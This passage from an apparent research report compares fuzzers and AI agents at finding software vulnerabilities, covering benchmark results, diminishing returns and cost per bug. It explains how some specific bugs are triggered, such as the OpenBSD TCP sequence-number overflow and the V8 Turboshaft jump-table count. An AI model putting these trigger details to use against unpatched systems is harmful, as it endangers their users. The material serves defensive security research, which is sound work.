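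matklad's remedy is to compare the program's output with a known right answer, for example from a second version of the algorithm that is slow but simple. A small fuzzer that matklad wrote for `regex` found a different bug in the same version, and then the one matklad was after. matklad calls the argument very weak, because the fuzzer's author knew which bug to look for. Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, a conference talk, covers the harder job of building such checks for site isolation, the barrier that keeps websites apart inside a browser.

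These checks take work, and most fit only one program, but a language model can do some of that work. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe et al., 2025) describes an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, infers rules the code should obey, and uses them as the oracle in tests that run on many randomly generated inputs. For a compression library, one rule would be that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

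An agent can also skip the written check and reason directly about the code. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.6 looking for bugs similar to ones developers had already fixed, spotting patterns that tend to cause problems, and working out which input would break a piece of logic. But an agent can misjudge what the developers intended, and a sanitizer won't correct that mistake.

### Anthropic's test on 21 logic bugs

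In December 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well its models find logic bugs, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers collected 21 such bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026 and since fixed. Nine came from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each fix and tried four methods.

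In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests its suspicions. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the code is correct, and any step that fails points to a possible bug. Unlike in Anthropic's October work with Rocq, no proof checker verifies the argument. In AI-assisted fuzzing, the model writes the checks and a fuzzer searches for inputs that break them. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and uses a solver to find values that send the program down a chosen path. On GitHub's small web server, a solver could calculate that a `padding` of 4312 makes the divisor zero.

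A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input that gave different results before and after the developers' fix. Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 submissions per run, and one success across the three runs was enough. In half of the trials, the model also received the rule that the bug broke.

| Method | Found without the rule, of 21 | Found with the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
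| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

In the Russian news report *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, Antipov (2026) credits symbolic execution with finding 13 bugs when the model had the rule. Pogorelec explains that the model found those 13 by reading the code, and that the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two.

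Code review's lead over fuzzing is very unlikely to be luck, even on so small a set of bugs. If the two methods were equally good, each bug that only one of them found would be equally likely to be found by either. In the trials without the rule, code review found all 11 such bugs, and a split that one-sided would arise by chance 1 time in 1,024. Code review's lead over informal proofs, 11 bugs to 8, is much weaker evidence of a real difference. A gap of three would arise by chance at least a quarter of the time, however many bugs both methods found.

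Supplying the rule nearly doubled the score for code review and more than doubled it for proofs. Once Mythos 5 knew what was wrong, it could almost always build an input that triggered the bug, so the hard part for these bugs was noticing the broken rule. GPT-4.1 could rarely build such an input on CyberGym, even when it was given the fix. The cheaper models that AISLE tested also had a large hint. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that AISLE gave them the code snippets from Anthropic's public samples.

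Fuzzing found only one bug even with the rule, so a missing oracle can't fully explain its low score. The model may have turned the rule into a poor check, or the fuzzer may have run out of time before reaching the failing state. matklad's `regex` example suggests that a person who thinks carefully about the check can do better. Anthropic sells the models it was testing and designed all four methods it compared. Neural fuzzers looked much better than ordinary ones until Nicolae and colleagues set up the ordinary ones properly. A fuzzing specialist should therefore have a chance to set up the fuzzing side of the test.

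The choice of bugs also limits the result. Two programs supplied 17 of the 21 bugs, and in the fuzzing benchmarks, results on one program poorly predicted results on another. Bugs that ordinary sanitizers could catch would not have suited the test, so the result doesn't show how the methods compare on memory errors.

The grading may be slightly generous because the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the broken rule. If a random valid input had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a bug, 1,000 random submissions would have a 63% chance of exposing it. Fuzzing's near-zero score suggests that such lucky successes were rare.

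#### Newer models and memory

Anthropic also ran code review, without the rule, with nine models. Of the 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

All 21 bugs were public, so the newer models could have read about them in training. To check, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the source code. Antipov reports that newer models remember some of them, so recall may explain part of the improvement. Even a vague memory could matter a lot, since Mythos 5 went from 11 bugs to 20 when given a hint about which rule the old code broke. Asking without the code may also miss memories that seeing the code would prompt.

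Bugs outside the benchmark are better evidence. The models and methods together found 316 of them in the old versions of the test programs. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. A model can't have memorised public reports of those 127, because nobody had reported them, although the developers may not accept them all as bugs.

### Logic bugs in current software

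Anthropic then ran the best-performing methods on current software and found several faults that a sanitizer would not notice. The proof method found more than 100 faults in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs that users load into the kernel are safe to run. In one dating from 2020, the verifier misapplied a pointer rule to a 32-bit comparison and so approved programs that could read memory they should not. The verifier doesn't crash when this happens, because it only returns the wrong result.

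Code review found a flaw in a macOS helper program that runs with full system privileges. The flaw let any local user change who owned system files. Antipov says Apple's newer hardware memory protections do nothing against this kind of bug. Another flaw, in the open-source hardware security project Caliptra, let an attacker swap the firmware after the system checked it but before the system loaded it.

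The Rust compiler is a more mixed case. Rust is supposed to prevent programs written without its `unsafe` keyword from misusing memory, and Claude found several dozen ways around this protection. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. The compiler had accepted such programs since 2019. Miri, a checker for Rust programs, reports the error when it runs the example, so an oracle already existed. A fuzzer could in principle have found the bug by generating Rust programs and using Miri to run the ones that compiled. Around 178 similar problems remain open in Rust's issue tracker, so the Rust developers knew that the protection had gaps.

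Agents find some kinds of logic bugs better than others. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested models on a common mistake in web applications, where the software shows a private record to anyone who supplies its number, without checking who is asking. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations by the share of known bugs it found, and an earlier Claude model found 69% more with the same precision. Semgrep sells security tools and could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own scaffold, so the comparison between models is imperfect. Still, finding this kind of bug requires checking every request an application accepts, so thoroughness may matter more than insight.

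### Two harmless faults in OpenBSD

Some bugs cause an ordinary crash, but only under a combination of conditions that random inputs almost never meet. One example is the oldest bug that Carlini and colleagues report, which had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The developers have since fixed it.

The bug concerns TCP, the protocol that numbers the bytes sent between computers so that the receiver can confirm which ones arrived. Suppose an OpenBSD machine has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, here just bytes 11 to 14. A later confirmation can remove a gap, or add one to the end of the list if the range it confirms starts beyond the highest byte confirmed so far.

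The first fault is that OpenBSD checked that the end of a confirmed range was valid but didn't check the start. This is usually harmless, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming 1 to 10.

The second fault appears when a single confirmation removes the only gap and adds a new one. The code tries to attach the new gap to a list it has just emptied, and the kernel crashes. This looks impossible, because a range must start at or before byte 11 to remove the gap and after byte 20 to add one.

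An integer overflow makes it possible. TCP sequence numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero, so OpenBSD determined which of two numbers came first by subtracting them and checking the sign of the result. This fails when the numbers are about 2³¹ or more apart. The same thing happens with 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, if differences above 127 are treated as negative. If a range starts at 140, then 140 − 11 is 129, which is treated as −127, so 140 appears to come before 11. But 140 − 20 is 120, so 140 also appears to come after 20.

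In the 8-bit version, only about nine of the 256 possible starting numbers satisfy both conditions. With 32-bit numbers and the same gap, roughly 1 in 480 million do. A wider gap would improve the odds. Bit flipping, which fuzzers often do, would also help, since flipping the top bit of a 32-bit number moves it by exactly 2³¹. But such a number also has to arrive on an open connection with exactly one gap left in the list. Coverage probably gives little help, because normal traffic already removes gaps and adds them, though never both at once for this reason.

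Reading the code makes the bug easier to find because noticing one fault can lead to the next. Someone who sees that the code doesn't check the start of the range can ask what a very unusual value would do there. Detecting the crash requires no special oracle, so the advantage of reading the code is in the search, as with the FFmpeg flaw. However, Carlini and colleagues do not mention how much the OpenBSD code had been fuzzed, and a fuzzer had no realistic chance of finding the bug without a harness that kept a connection open.

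### Starting from old bugs

AFuzz uses old bug reports as seeds and looks for each known mistake in many places. Park and Yun ran it on V8 for about a month, covering about 750 of their 3,146 reports. It found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates. Four were vulnerabilities that earned $35,000 in total from Google's reward programme, and two of the bugs received CVEs.

One of those two shows what the old reports contribute. Big Sleep had earlier found that Maglev, one of V8's compilers, stored the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits, so any count above 65,535 lost its upper bits. Triggering the bug took a JavaScript function with tens of thousands of local variables. AFuzz started from that report and found the same mistake in Turboshaft, another V8 compiler. The trigger there was a program in WebAssembly, a low-level format that browsers also run, with two jump tables of 33,000 entries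 each that led to the same place. One table was not enough because V8 allows at most 65,520 entries per table.

A fuzzer that mutates the old JavaScript file will not produce that WebAssembly program, and it gets no useful feedback as a table grows. Park and Yun attribute such misses mainly to logic bugs that cause no visible failure. Their example doesn't fit that explanation very well, because the debug version of V8 has an assertion that checks the size of the count. A fuzzer using that version would have reported the bug the first time it was triggered, so the difficulty was in finding an input that triggers it.

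Google runs Fuzzilli on V8 continuously, so Fuzzilli had apparently missed the 37 bugs that were not duplicates. Other fuzzers might still be able to find them. For example, a generator that deliberately tried sizes just above 65,536 might have found the Turboshaft bug quickly. Big Sleep had also missed the Turboshaft bug, despite finding a closely related one, which is another sign that different agents' searches overlap little.

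AFuzz also works on other software. With seeds from V8, it found 19 bugs, one of them a duplicate, in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari. But it needs old bug reports, which makers of closed-source software seldom publish. A simpler setup, with one agent that divided up its own work, did about as well as AFuzz's four-stage pipeline, so AFuzz's results probably come mostly from the model and the old reports.

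### Whether agents find more serious bugs

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the types of vulnerabilities that people discover. The most important change would be a larger share of flaws that allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network. But a larger share among AI-found vulnerabilities would not by itself show that agents are better at finding serious bugs, because AI companies choose what to look for and what to report.

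A fuzzer reports whatever fails, while the scaffold that Carlini and colleagues use favours serious bugs by ranking files and discarding minor findings. The researchers also concentrate on memory errors, partly because most critical software is written in languages that permit them and partly because their team knows how to exploit them.

Selective reporting can make an agent's bugs look more serious than a fuzzer's. Suppose an agent and a fuzzer each find 1,000 bugs, and 50 of each allow remote code execution. The fuzzer's operator reports every bug, so 5% of its reported bugs allow remote code execution. The AI company reports only the 200 bugs it considers most serious, which include 40 of the 50, so its share is 20%. That is four times the fuzzer's share, even though the two methods found equally serious bugs.

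Fuzzing data has selection bias too. Ding and Le Goues could link very few OSS-Fuzz reports to CVEs, and most of those were dangerous memory errors. A study that compares only CVEs could therefore make fuzzers look better at finding serious bugs than they are. It isn't obvious which bias is larger.

On V8, before most of this filtering, vulnerabilities made up a larger share of Fuzzilli's reports than of Big Sleep's, but V8 is only one program. A better test would be a blind severity review of a random sample of all the bugs each method reported in the same code.

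### What fuzzers still do better

The evidence so far supports a rough division by type of bug.

| Type of bug | Fuzzers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors close to ordinary inputs | Strong wherever a harness reaches the code | Strong; in CRSBench, Claude Code missed only 6 of the 80 bugs that fuzzers found |
| Memory errors that need a rare state | Weak without special feedback | Strong in the published cases, which companies chose to publish |
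| Hangs and excessive memory use | Strong and automatic | Seldom the target |
| Wrong answers | Possible with a check for that program | About half of Anthropic's set without hints |
| Broken access rules | Possible with a check for that program | Mixed, from the macOS flaw to Semgrep's poor result |
| Timing of simultaneous operations | Hard, according to Groß and Smith | A few finds, such as the macOS flaw, which Apple blamed on timing |

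Fuzzers quickly start testing new code, as Fuzzilli does with V8. Google could run Big Sleep more than once a day, but each extra agent run costs much more than another second of fuzzing.

Fuzzers can also do billions of runs that find nothing, so they can readily find a failure that occurs once in a billion runs. An agent that runs the program a few hundred times must find the same failure by reasoning, and the code may give it no reason to check some interactions.

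A fuzzer's lack of understanding helps there, because it keeps trying combinations that nobody had a reason to examine. matklad built a fuzzer for one known `regex` bug, and it found a different bug first.

A developer can usually confirm a fuzzer's report by running the saved input, but needs more judgement to confirm a claim that code breaks an unwritten rule. Faisal reports that Carlini, who is not a Rust expert, asked experienced Rust developers to verify the compiler bug before filing it, and held back other candidates until someone could check them.

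Finally, a harness can be reused after the first search. When a fuzzer misses a bug, matklad advises developers to fix the fuzzer first, improving it until it finds that bug and related ones, and only then fix the software. The improved fuzzer then tests every later version. An agent's finding can also help test later versions if someone turns the rule the agent noticed into a check that a fuzzer can run.

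## How returns fall as a search goes on

The longer a fuzz harness runs on the same code, the more rarely it finds a new bug. Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how steep this decline is in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*. The decline matters for judging agents because companies often compare an agent's first weeks on a program with a fuzzer's fifth or tenth year.

### The exponential cost of new bugs

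Böhme and Falk ran libFuzzer for six hours on 263 OSS-Fuzz programs, four times each, and on 25 benchmark programs with known vulnerabilities, 20 times each. They also ran AFL on six open-source programs, for 90 days on libxml2 and four days on the others. They discarded the existing seed corpora for the OSS-Fuzz programs because libFuzzer often stopped finding new behaviour almost at once when it started from them.

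The researchers estimated how much extra machines would help by rescaling time to simulate them. If one machine found a bug after 40 minutes, they assumed that eight machines would find it after five. This is the best possible case, in which the machines share every useful input instantly.

Each time the number of machines doubled, the search found about the same number of additional bugs. A straight-line fit of bugs found against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation in the bug counts. For example, if one machine finds ten bugs in a day and two machines find eleven, then four machines find twelve, and finding 20 takes 1,024 machines. Extra machines help much more with finding the same bugs sooner. The benchmark vulnerabilities that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes to find would take 512 machines less than a minute.

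Böhme and Falk calculated that speed-up by dividing the times by 512. They actually measured how bugs accumulate over time. Real machines do worse than the ideal. In a small test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers with separate corpora scaled little better than 32 blind ones. Some programs also fell short of the law even under ideal sharing. On Wireshark, for example, 64 simulated machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

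The explanation lies in how unequal bugs are. If the chance that one input triggers bug *i* is *pᵢ*, a blind fuzzer that has run *n* inputs expects to have found

S(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

bugs, and it usually finds a given bug after about 1/*pᵢ* inputs. Now suppose that the easiest bug has a chance of 1 in 1,000, the next 1 in 2,000, the next 1 in 4,000, and so on. The fuzzer needs about 1,000 inputs for the first bug, 512,000 for the tenth and 524 million for the twentieth. When Böhme and Falk simulated a program with 1,000 targets spread out in roughly this way, they got the same straight line as in their data. If all the bugs were equally likely, the law would fail, and ten times the effort would find most of them. They infer the uneven spread from the shape of their curves and did not measure it bug by bug.

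Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with a hypothetical in which Google's 25,000 machines find nothing new in a month, but 100 times as many find five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker would need about 250 million machines to find five more. Böhme and Falk also put the chance that an attacker with twice Google's larger fleet finds a bug at 15% or less, which looks too low. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so five bugs is about 0.75 per doubling, which gives about an even chance of finding at least one.

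The law applies to a single fuzzer that nobody improves. Cornelius Aschermann, a security researcher whose reply Böhme and Falk quote, pointed out that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find a given bug by orders of magnitude. A new method, whether an agent or a well-designed fuzzer, has its own set of easy and hard bugs, so its returns start high again before they fall.

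### The chance that the next run finds something new

Two years earlier, Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, had borrowed a way to measure this decline from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rain forest never catches every species. But if many of the species in the sample turned up only once, there are probably many more that the ecologist has not seen. Böhme treats each test input as a caught insect and each new path through the program as a species. The discovery probability, the chance that the next input finds something new, is then roughly

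*U* ≈ *f₁* / *n*,

where *f₁* is the number of things found exactly once and *n* is the number of inputs. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces through Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine.

Böhme tried it on a week-long AFL campaign on libjpeg-turbo, an image library:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
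| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |

AFL's own display would have misled its user into thinking that discoveries were speeding up when they were becoming rarer. At 12 hours it showed that the last new path had been found 18 minutes earlier, and at 24 hours only 31 seconds earlier. The campaign found no crashes, but *U* still gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one, because a crash would also be something new.

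*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the framework as independent of how a tester generates the tests, so it is reasonable to try it on agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 1,000 agent runs on a program at $20 each. The runs find 30 different bugs, 18 of which appeared in only one run each. The next run then has about a 1.8% chance of finding a new bug, so the company should expect to need about 56 more runs, costing about $1,100, to find one. A press release would probably quote the average cost so far, which is only $667 per bug.

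If agents follow Böhme and Falk's law, the discovery probability halves each time the total number of runs doubles. The second 1,000 runs would then find about 12 or 13 new bugs at roughly $1,600 each, and the next 2,000 would find the same number at $3,200 each.

These figures are rough because they rest on only 18 bugs. If another six bugs turned up exactly twice, a 95% interval for the discovery probability runs from about 0.7% to 2.9%, so the next bug could plausibly cost from $700 to $2,700.

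One run can also find several bugs, so the expected number of new findings per run, which Good-Turing estimates, can be much higher than the chance of finding anything new. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) estimate that chance by dividing the number of runs that contain at least one singleton, a finding seen only once, by the total number of runs. If the company's 18 singletons came from six runs with three each, the chance that the next run finds anything new is 0.6%, but the expected number of new bugs per run is still 1.8%. The expected number is the right one for calculating the cost per bug, while the chance is better for deciding whether to stop. In fuzzing campaigns on eight programs, a tester who relied on Good-Turing would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping as one who used Lee and Böhme's estimate.

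### When the estimate misleads

The calculation assumes that every run is a draw from the same distribution. Agent searches often break this assumption. Anthropic, for example, gives each agent a different file and starts with the most promising ones. Later runs get less promising files, so an estimate from the early runs is too optimistic.

A single pass with one run per file is even less informative. Suppose it finds 30 bugs, each of which an agent could find only when assigned one particular file. All 30 are singletons however skilled the agent is, so the singleton count doesn't show how many bugs remain. If the agent finds any given bug 90% of the time, there were about 33 to find, and a second pass would find about three more. If it finds each one 10% of the time, there were about 300, and a second pass would find about 27 more. A company can avoid this problem by picking the file for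 each run at random, with replacement, so that every run comes from the same distribution.

Agents that share notes cause a similar problem. Park and Yun's AFuzz skips anything an earlier agent has examined. If it did this perfectly, no bug would be found twice, and the estimate would equal the number of bugs found per run so far, no matter how few bugs were left.

Coverage feedback biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because the fuzzer gets better as it goes. In the earlier example of a program that crashes on the letters H and I, a fuzzer with only "AA" in its corpus has no chance of triggering the crash by changing one byte. Once it keeps "HA", the chance is 1 in 512. An estimate from the earlier inputs would not include this increase. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, Böhme extrapolated from ten minutes of fuzzing that statement coverage would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% by the 15th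 minute, but it reached 83.3%.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) analysed adaptive bias, the error that arises when an estimate ignores how the chance of a discovery can rise during a campaign. It proposed two new classes of estimator that allow for this rise. Shirai and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the older estimates significantly understate the remaining risk. Lee and Böhme later argued that Good-Turing overstates it, because one input that enters a new part of the program can create hundreds of singletons at once. The two errors partly cancel, but Lee and Böhme's estimator still cut the error by up to a factor of ten on coverage-guided campaigns.

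Agents that work independently from the same prompt have no adaptive bias, but it arises when agents look for variants of bugs that others have found, because each discovery makes similar bugs easier to reach.

### Saturation

Fuzzing researchers call a campaign saturated when it rarely finds anything new. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme et al., 2023) looked for the point at which coverage stops growing, using week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. On a logarithmic time axis, coverage showed a ceiling for only one program and rose in a straight line for most of the others, as the exponential cost law predicts. On an ordinary time axis, coverage always seems to level off, even while it is still growing.

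Every statistical method tested for estimating a campaign's maximum code coverage predicted false peaks, so a campaign that reached the predicted maximum could still cover more code.

Even so, OSS-Fuzz looked saturated. Of 138 projects, 72% covered no more functions than they had five months earlier, and the rest gained a median of just over 2%. The sample is not typical, because Liyanage and colleagues had to leave out projects with more than one harness. Flat coverage also does not prove that a fuzzer has reached its limit. After three years of steady fuzzing, five more months add only 14% to the total effort, or about a fifth of a doubling. The law predicts very little growth over such a period even when there is much left to find.

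A tester can still use the falling rate to decide when to stop. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues consider a rule that ends a campaign when the rate drops below, say, ten new branches per 15 minutes, and study how to forecast when that will happen. AI companies could do the equivalent by publishing the number of new bugs per thousand dollars over the course of a scan, not just the final total.

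### Old bugs and new bugs

Software that is still being developed contains accumulated old bugs, and developers add new ones as they change the code. A new method's first pass finds mostly old bugs, so its early results are weak evidence of what it will find later.

Suppose a program has 100 old bugs that an agent could find, and developers add two more each month. The agent scans the whole program monthly and finds 60% of the bugs present each time. It finds 60 in the first month, then 25, 11 and 6, and the monthly total eventually falls to about two. The agent finds about 120 bugs in the first year, whereas multiplying the first month's total by 12 would predict 720. The real decline would probably be slower, because some bugs are harder to find than others and would survive many scans.

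OSS-Fuzz's returns declined like this after projects enrolled, and agents are probably still near the start of their decline. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* that models from the Chinese company Z.ai found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. The oldest dated from 1981, and the average age was 26.6 years, about 16 years older than OSS-Fuzz. These bugs are almost entirely stock, and nobody can find them again once developers have fixed them.

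There is less evidence on the flow of new vulnerabilities. Once a day, Google runs its agents on every change to Chrome's code. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before release, one of them critical, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. That number is a much better guide to what agents will find in Chrome in a normal month than any total from a first scan, though a stronger model could find more.

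The stock of undiscovered vulnerabilities may never run out. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense, which would mean there is always another to find between any two. A given method can still run out of bugs worth finding, because the remaining ones may cost more to find than anyone will pay. Each stronger model then makes more of those bugs affordable to find.

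### What else the budget could have bought

If an agent finds 30 bugs in a program that has already been fuzzed continuously for five years, the significance of that result depends on what the same money would otherwise have bought. There are at least three possibilities.

One way to judge an agent is to compare it with letting the old fuzzing campaign continue. If the campaign found ten bugs in its last doubling, from two and a half years to five, the law predicts about a quarter of a bug in the next month. Almost anything new would find more. In Team Atlanta's Java test, Jazzer exploited no more vulnerabilities when given 33 times as much processor time. A company that reports only what its agent found in heavily fuzzed code is, in effect, comparing the agent with continued fuzzing, which is the easiest comparison to win.

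A new fuzzing campaign is harder for an agent to beat than a long-running one. Liyanage and colleagues define a fuzzer's search space by its harness and seeds as well as the tool itself, so new harnesses give it new code to search and new easy bugs to find, as Google's AI-written harnesses did. The main obstacle to new campaigns has been labour. CERT Polska says that fuzzing takes many hours of preparation before each run, which its system is meant to remove. As preparation takes less work, agents will face a harder comparison. It is also the comparison that tests whether agents find bugs better than fuzzers do, because both are starting a new search.

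The company could also run the agent again on the same version of the code, without telling it what the first pass found. This would show how much of the first pass's success will last, though not whether agents beat fuzzers. If the second pass finds three new bugs and a fresh fuzzing campaign at the same price finds eight, the next dollar should go to fuzzing, even though the agent's first pass found 30. For the same reason, two methods that have run for different lengths of time should be compared by what each would find with its next thousand dollars, not by their average returns.

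### Repeated scans and different models

Few companies have published repeated scans, so the evidence that agents face falling returns is indirect. The best evidence comes from CRSBench, where Claude Code found 63% of 304 known bugs in a single trial and 80% over three. If every bug had a 63% chance of being found in each trial, three independent trials would have found 95%. The shortfall means that the agent finds some bugs nearly every time and others almost never, and the cost law arises from this kind of difference between bugs.

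Anthropic's public figures also look like a decline. In the five months or so after late May 2026, its open-source scans added about two-thirds as many candidates as they had produced before, but Anthropic may have scanned less while reviewers and maintainers worked through the backlog. AFuzz found nine bugs from 100 old reports in one experiment and a little over half as many per report in its month-long run. These were separate experiments, so the difference may not be due to bugs running out.

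Running the agent again helps partly because its choices vary from run to run. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by Aikido, a security company, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Combining the three runs substantially improved the results for most models but also left more findings to check.

Switching models may do more. In Echo's comparison of three models, which Mitchell reports, the models' lists of validated issues have 143 entries in total, 100 of which appear on only one list. By the Good-Turing rule, about 70% of the issues on a fourth, similar list would be new. That is far from saturation, though the rule assumes draws from one distribution, which three models from three companies hardly are. Echo also found that no model led on all three projects, but its test doesn't separate differences between models from chance variation in a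 single run, which Aikido's result suggests is large.

Some differences between models are not due to luck. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that three flagship models and two open ones all missed two bugs from Anthropic's Mythos announcement unless Semgrep gave them very revealing hints. Larger models do not always find more, however. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that a small model running on a laptop produced about as many findings on two applications as larger cloud models, including some that the others missed, though the findings may not be equally serious.

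Changing the question can matter as much as changing the model. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, had a bug that could crash a node when transactions overlapped in a certain way. In June 2026 its engineers repeatedly ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the faulty code, but it never found the bug. They then gave it a mathematical specification of what the code should do. It first produced a false proof that the code was correct, but found the bug when they asked it to look for a counterexample instead. More runs with the original prompt might have cost a great deal and found nothing.

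## What each found bug costs

The run in which Anthropic's model found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug cost under $50. It was one of about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, which together cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues published both figures and say the smaller one makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Other published costs per bug vary just as widely, mostly because they include different things.

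### The parts of the cost

A search has three kinds of cost, so the cost of each bug is

(*S* + *n* × *c* + *r* × *t*) / *b*.

*S* is the labour of setting up, which includes building the software and writing harnesses or an agent scaffold. *n* is the number of runs, including those that found nothing, and *c* is the average price of a run in processor time or tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). *r* is the number of reports to check, and *t* is the cost of checking one. *b* is the number of confirmed, distinct bugs.

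On OpenBSD, *n* was about 1,000 and *c* about $20. The search produced the main bug and several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, the tokens cost $500 per finding. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spent two days preparing the search and one hour checking each finding. That adds $5,600 and raises the cost to $640 per finding. If ten of the 40 turn out to be duplicates, the cost per distinct finding is about $850. The labour figures are invented, but Anthropic hired contractors to check reports by hand and has not published what they cost.

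The $50 figure is roughly what it would cost to find the bug again if you already knew which run to make, so it is useful for testing a newer model on the same file. The $20,000 figure is the cost of a search of this kind before anyone knows what is there.

The expected cost of finding a particular bug is the cost of a run divided by the chance that a run finds it. If one run in 1,000 found the OpenBSD bug, the best estimate is $20,000. But with only one success, a 95% interval for the chance goes from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so the expected cost could be anywhere from $3,600 to $790,000. Even this range assumes that the runs were interchangeable, which Anthropic's were not.

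### What to divide by

Companies also divide their spending by runs, files, lines of code, projects and candidates. These figures are easier to produce because nobody has to confirm a bug first.

Smith (2026), in *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan*, reports an estimate by the company Contrast Security that scanning two million lines of code with an AI tool costs about $315 in tokens, or 16 cents per thousand lines. This figure is useful for planning a budget but not for comparing methods, because it doesn't depend on how many bugs the scan finds. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that RepoAudit, a multi-agent system, cost an average of $172.77 per project. Someone still has to check which of RepoAudit's warnings are real.

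The table shows how much the choice matters, using searches that the report has already described.

| Divide by | Example | Cost of each | What the figure is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, or file | OpenBSD, one file per run | about $20 | Pricing one more attempt |
| Candidate | Gondar with GPT-5, 383 suspicious calls | about $6 | Pricing the examination of one suspicion |
| Reproduced vulnerability | OpenAI's Linux search, 1,724 | about $700 | Comparing with a fuzzer's crashes |
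| Working exploit | The same search, 948 | about $1,280 | Pricing proof that a flaw is serious |
| Reported bug | FuzzingBrain V2 on live software, 41 | about $93 | Pricing a report |
| Fixed bug | The same search, 23 | about $165 | Pricing an actual improvement |

The last two rows come from a trial in which Sheng and colleagues allotted about $200 to each project. Their results list 19 projects, or about $3,800 in total, but they found at least one bug in each. If they also scanned projects where they found none, the true cost per bug was higher. Some of the 18 unfixed bugs may be fixed later, which would lower the cost per fix.

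The best measure for judging a bug-finding method is its cost per distinct confirmed bug, or per distinct fixed bug if the developers have had enough time to make fixes.

### Published costs for agents

The next table lists the main published figures. Where a source gives only a total, the cost per bug is that total divided by the number of bugs. Radar Digital puts the Linux average at $1,279 per exploit.

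| Search | Spending | Bugs | Per bug | What the spending includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, OpenBSD | under $20,000 | several dozen | about $500, if 40 | All of about 1,000 runs; no human checking |
| Carlini and colleagues, FFmpeg | about $10,000 | "several" | unclear | Several hundred runs; no human checking |
| OpenAI, Linux kernel | $1.2 million | 948 | $1,279 | Model charges for finding, exploiting and patching |
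| Sheng and colleagues, FuzzingBrain V2 | $1,785.60 | 36 | $49.60 | Model charges for all 40 challenges, with the right harness supplied |
| OSS-CRS, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | $17.07 per trial | 244 | $25 to $64 | Model charges for three trials |
| Fleischer and colleagues, Gondar with GPT-5 | $2,428.83 | 37 | $66 | Model charges and processor time, with harnesses supplied |
| Fleischer and colleagues, Gondar with GLM-5 | $392.31 | 35 | $11.21 | The same |
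| *Revelio*, nine OSS-Fuzz projects | about $300 | 19 | $16 | Model charges; no human checking |
| AIxCC finals, all teams | about $152 per task | not comparable | not comparable | Finding and patching |

Most of the low figures come from bugs that researchers already knew about, and FuzzingBrain V2 had the right harness and sanitizer for each one. A search for unknown bugs in a program with five harnesses and three sanitizers would have 15 combinations to try, so it could cost up to 15 times as much, or about $740 per bug. Some combinations would find other bugs, which would lower the cost per bug.

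OpenAI's search cost the most per bug, but it also delivered the most, with a working exploit and a proposed patch for each of the 948 flaws. The cost per bug is hardest to estimate for FFmpeg. By April 2026 its developers had fixed three of the bugs, which works out to about $3,300 per fix, but many others were still going through disclosure.

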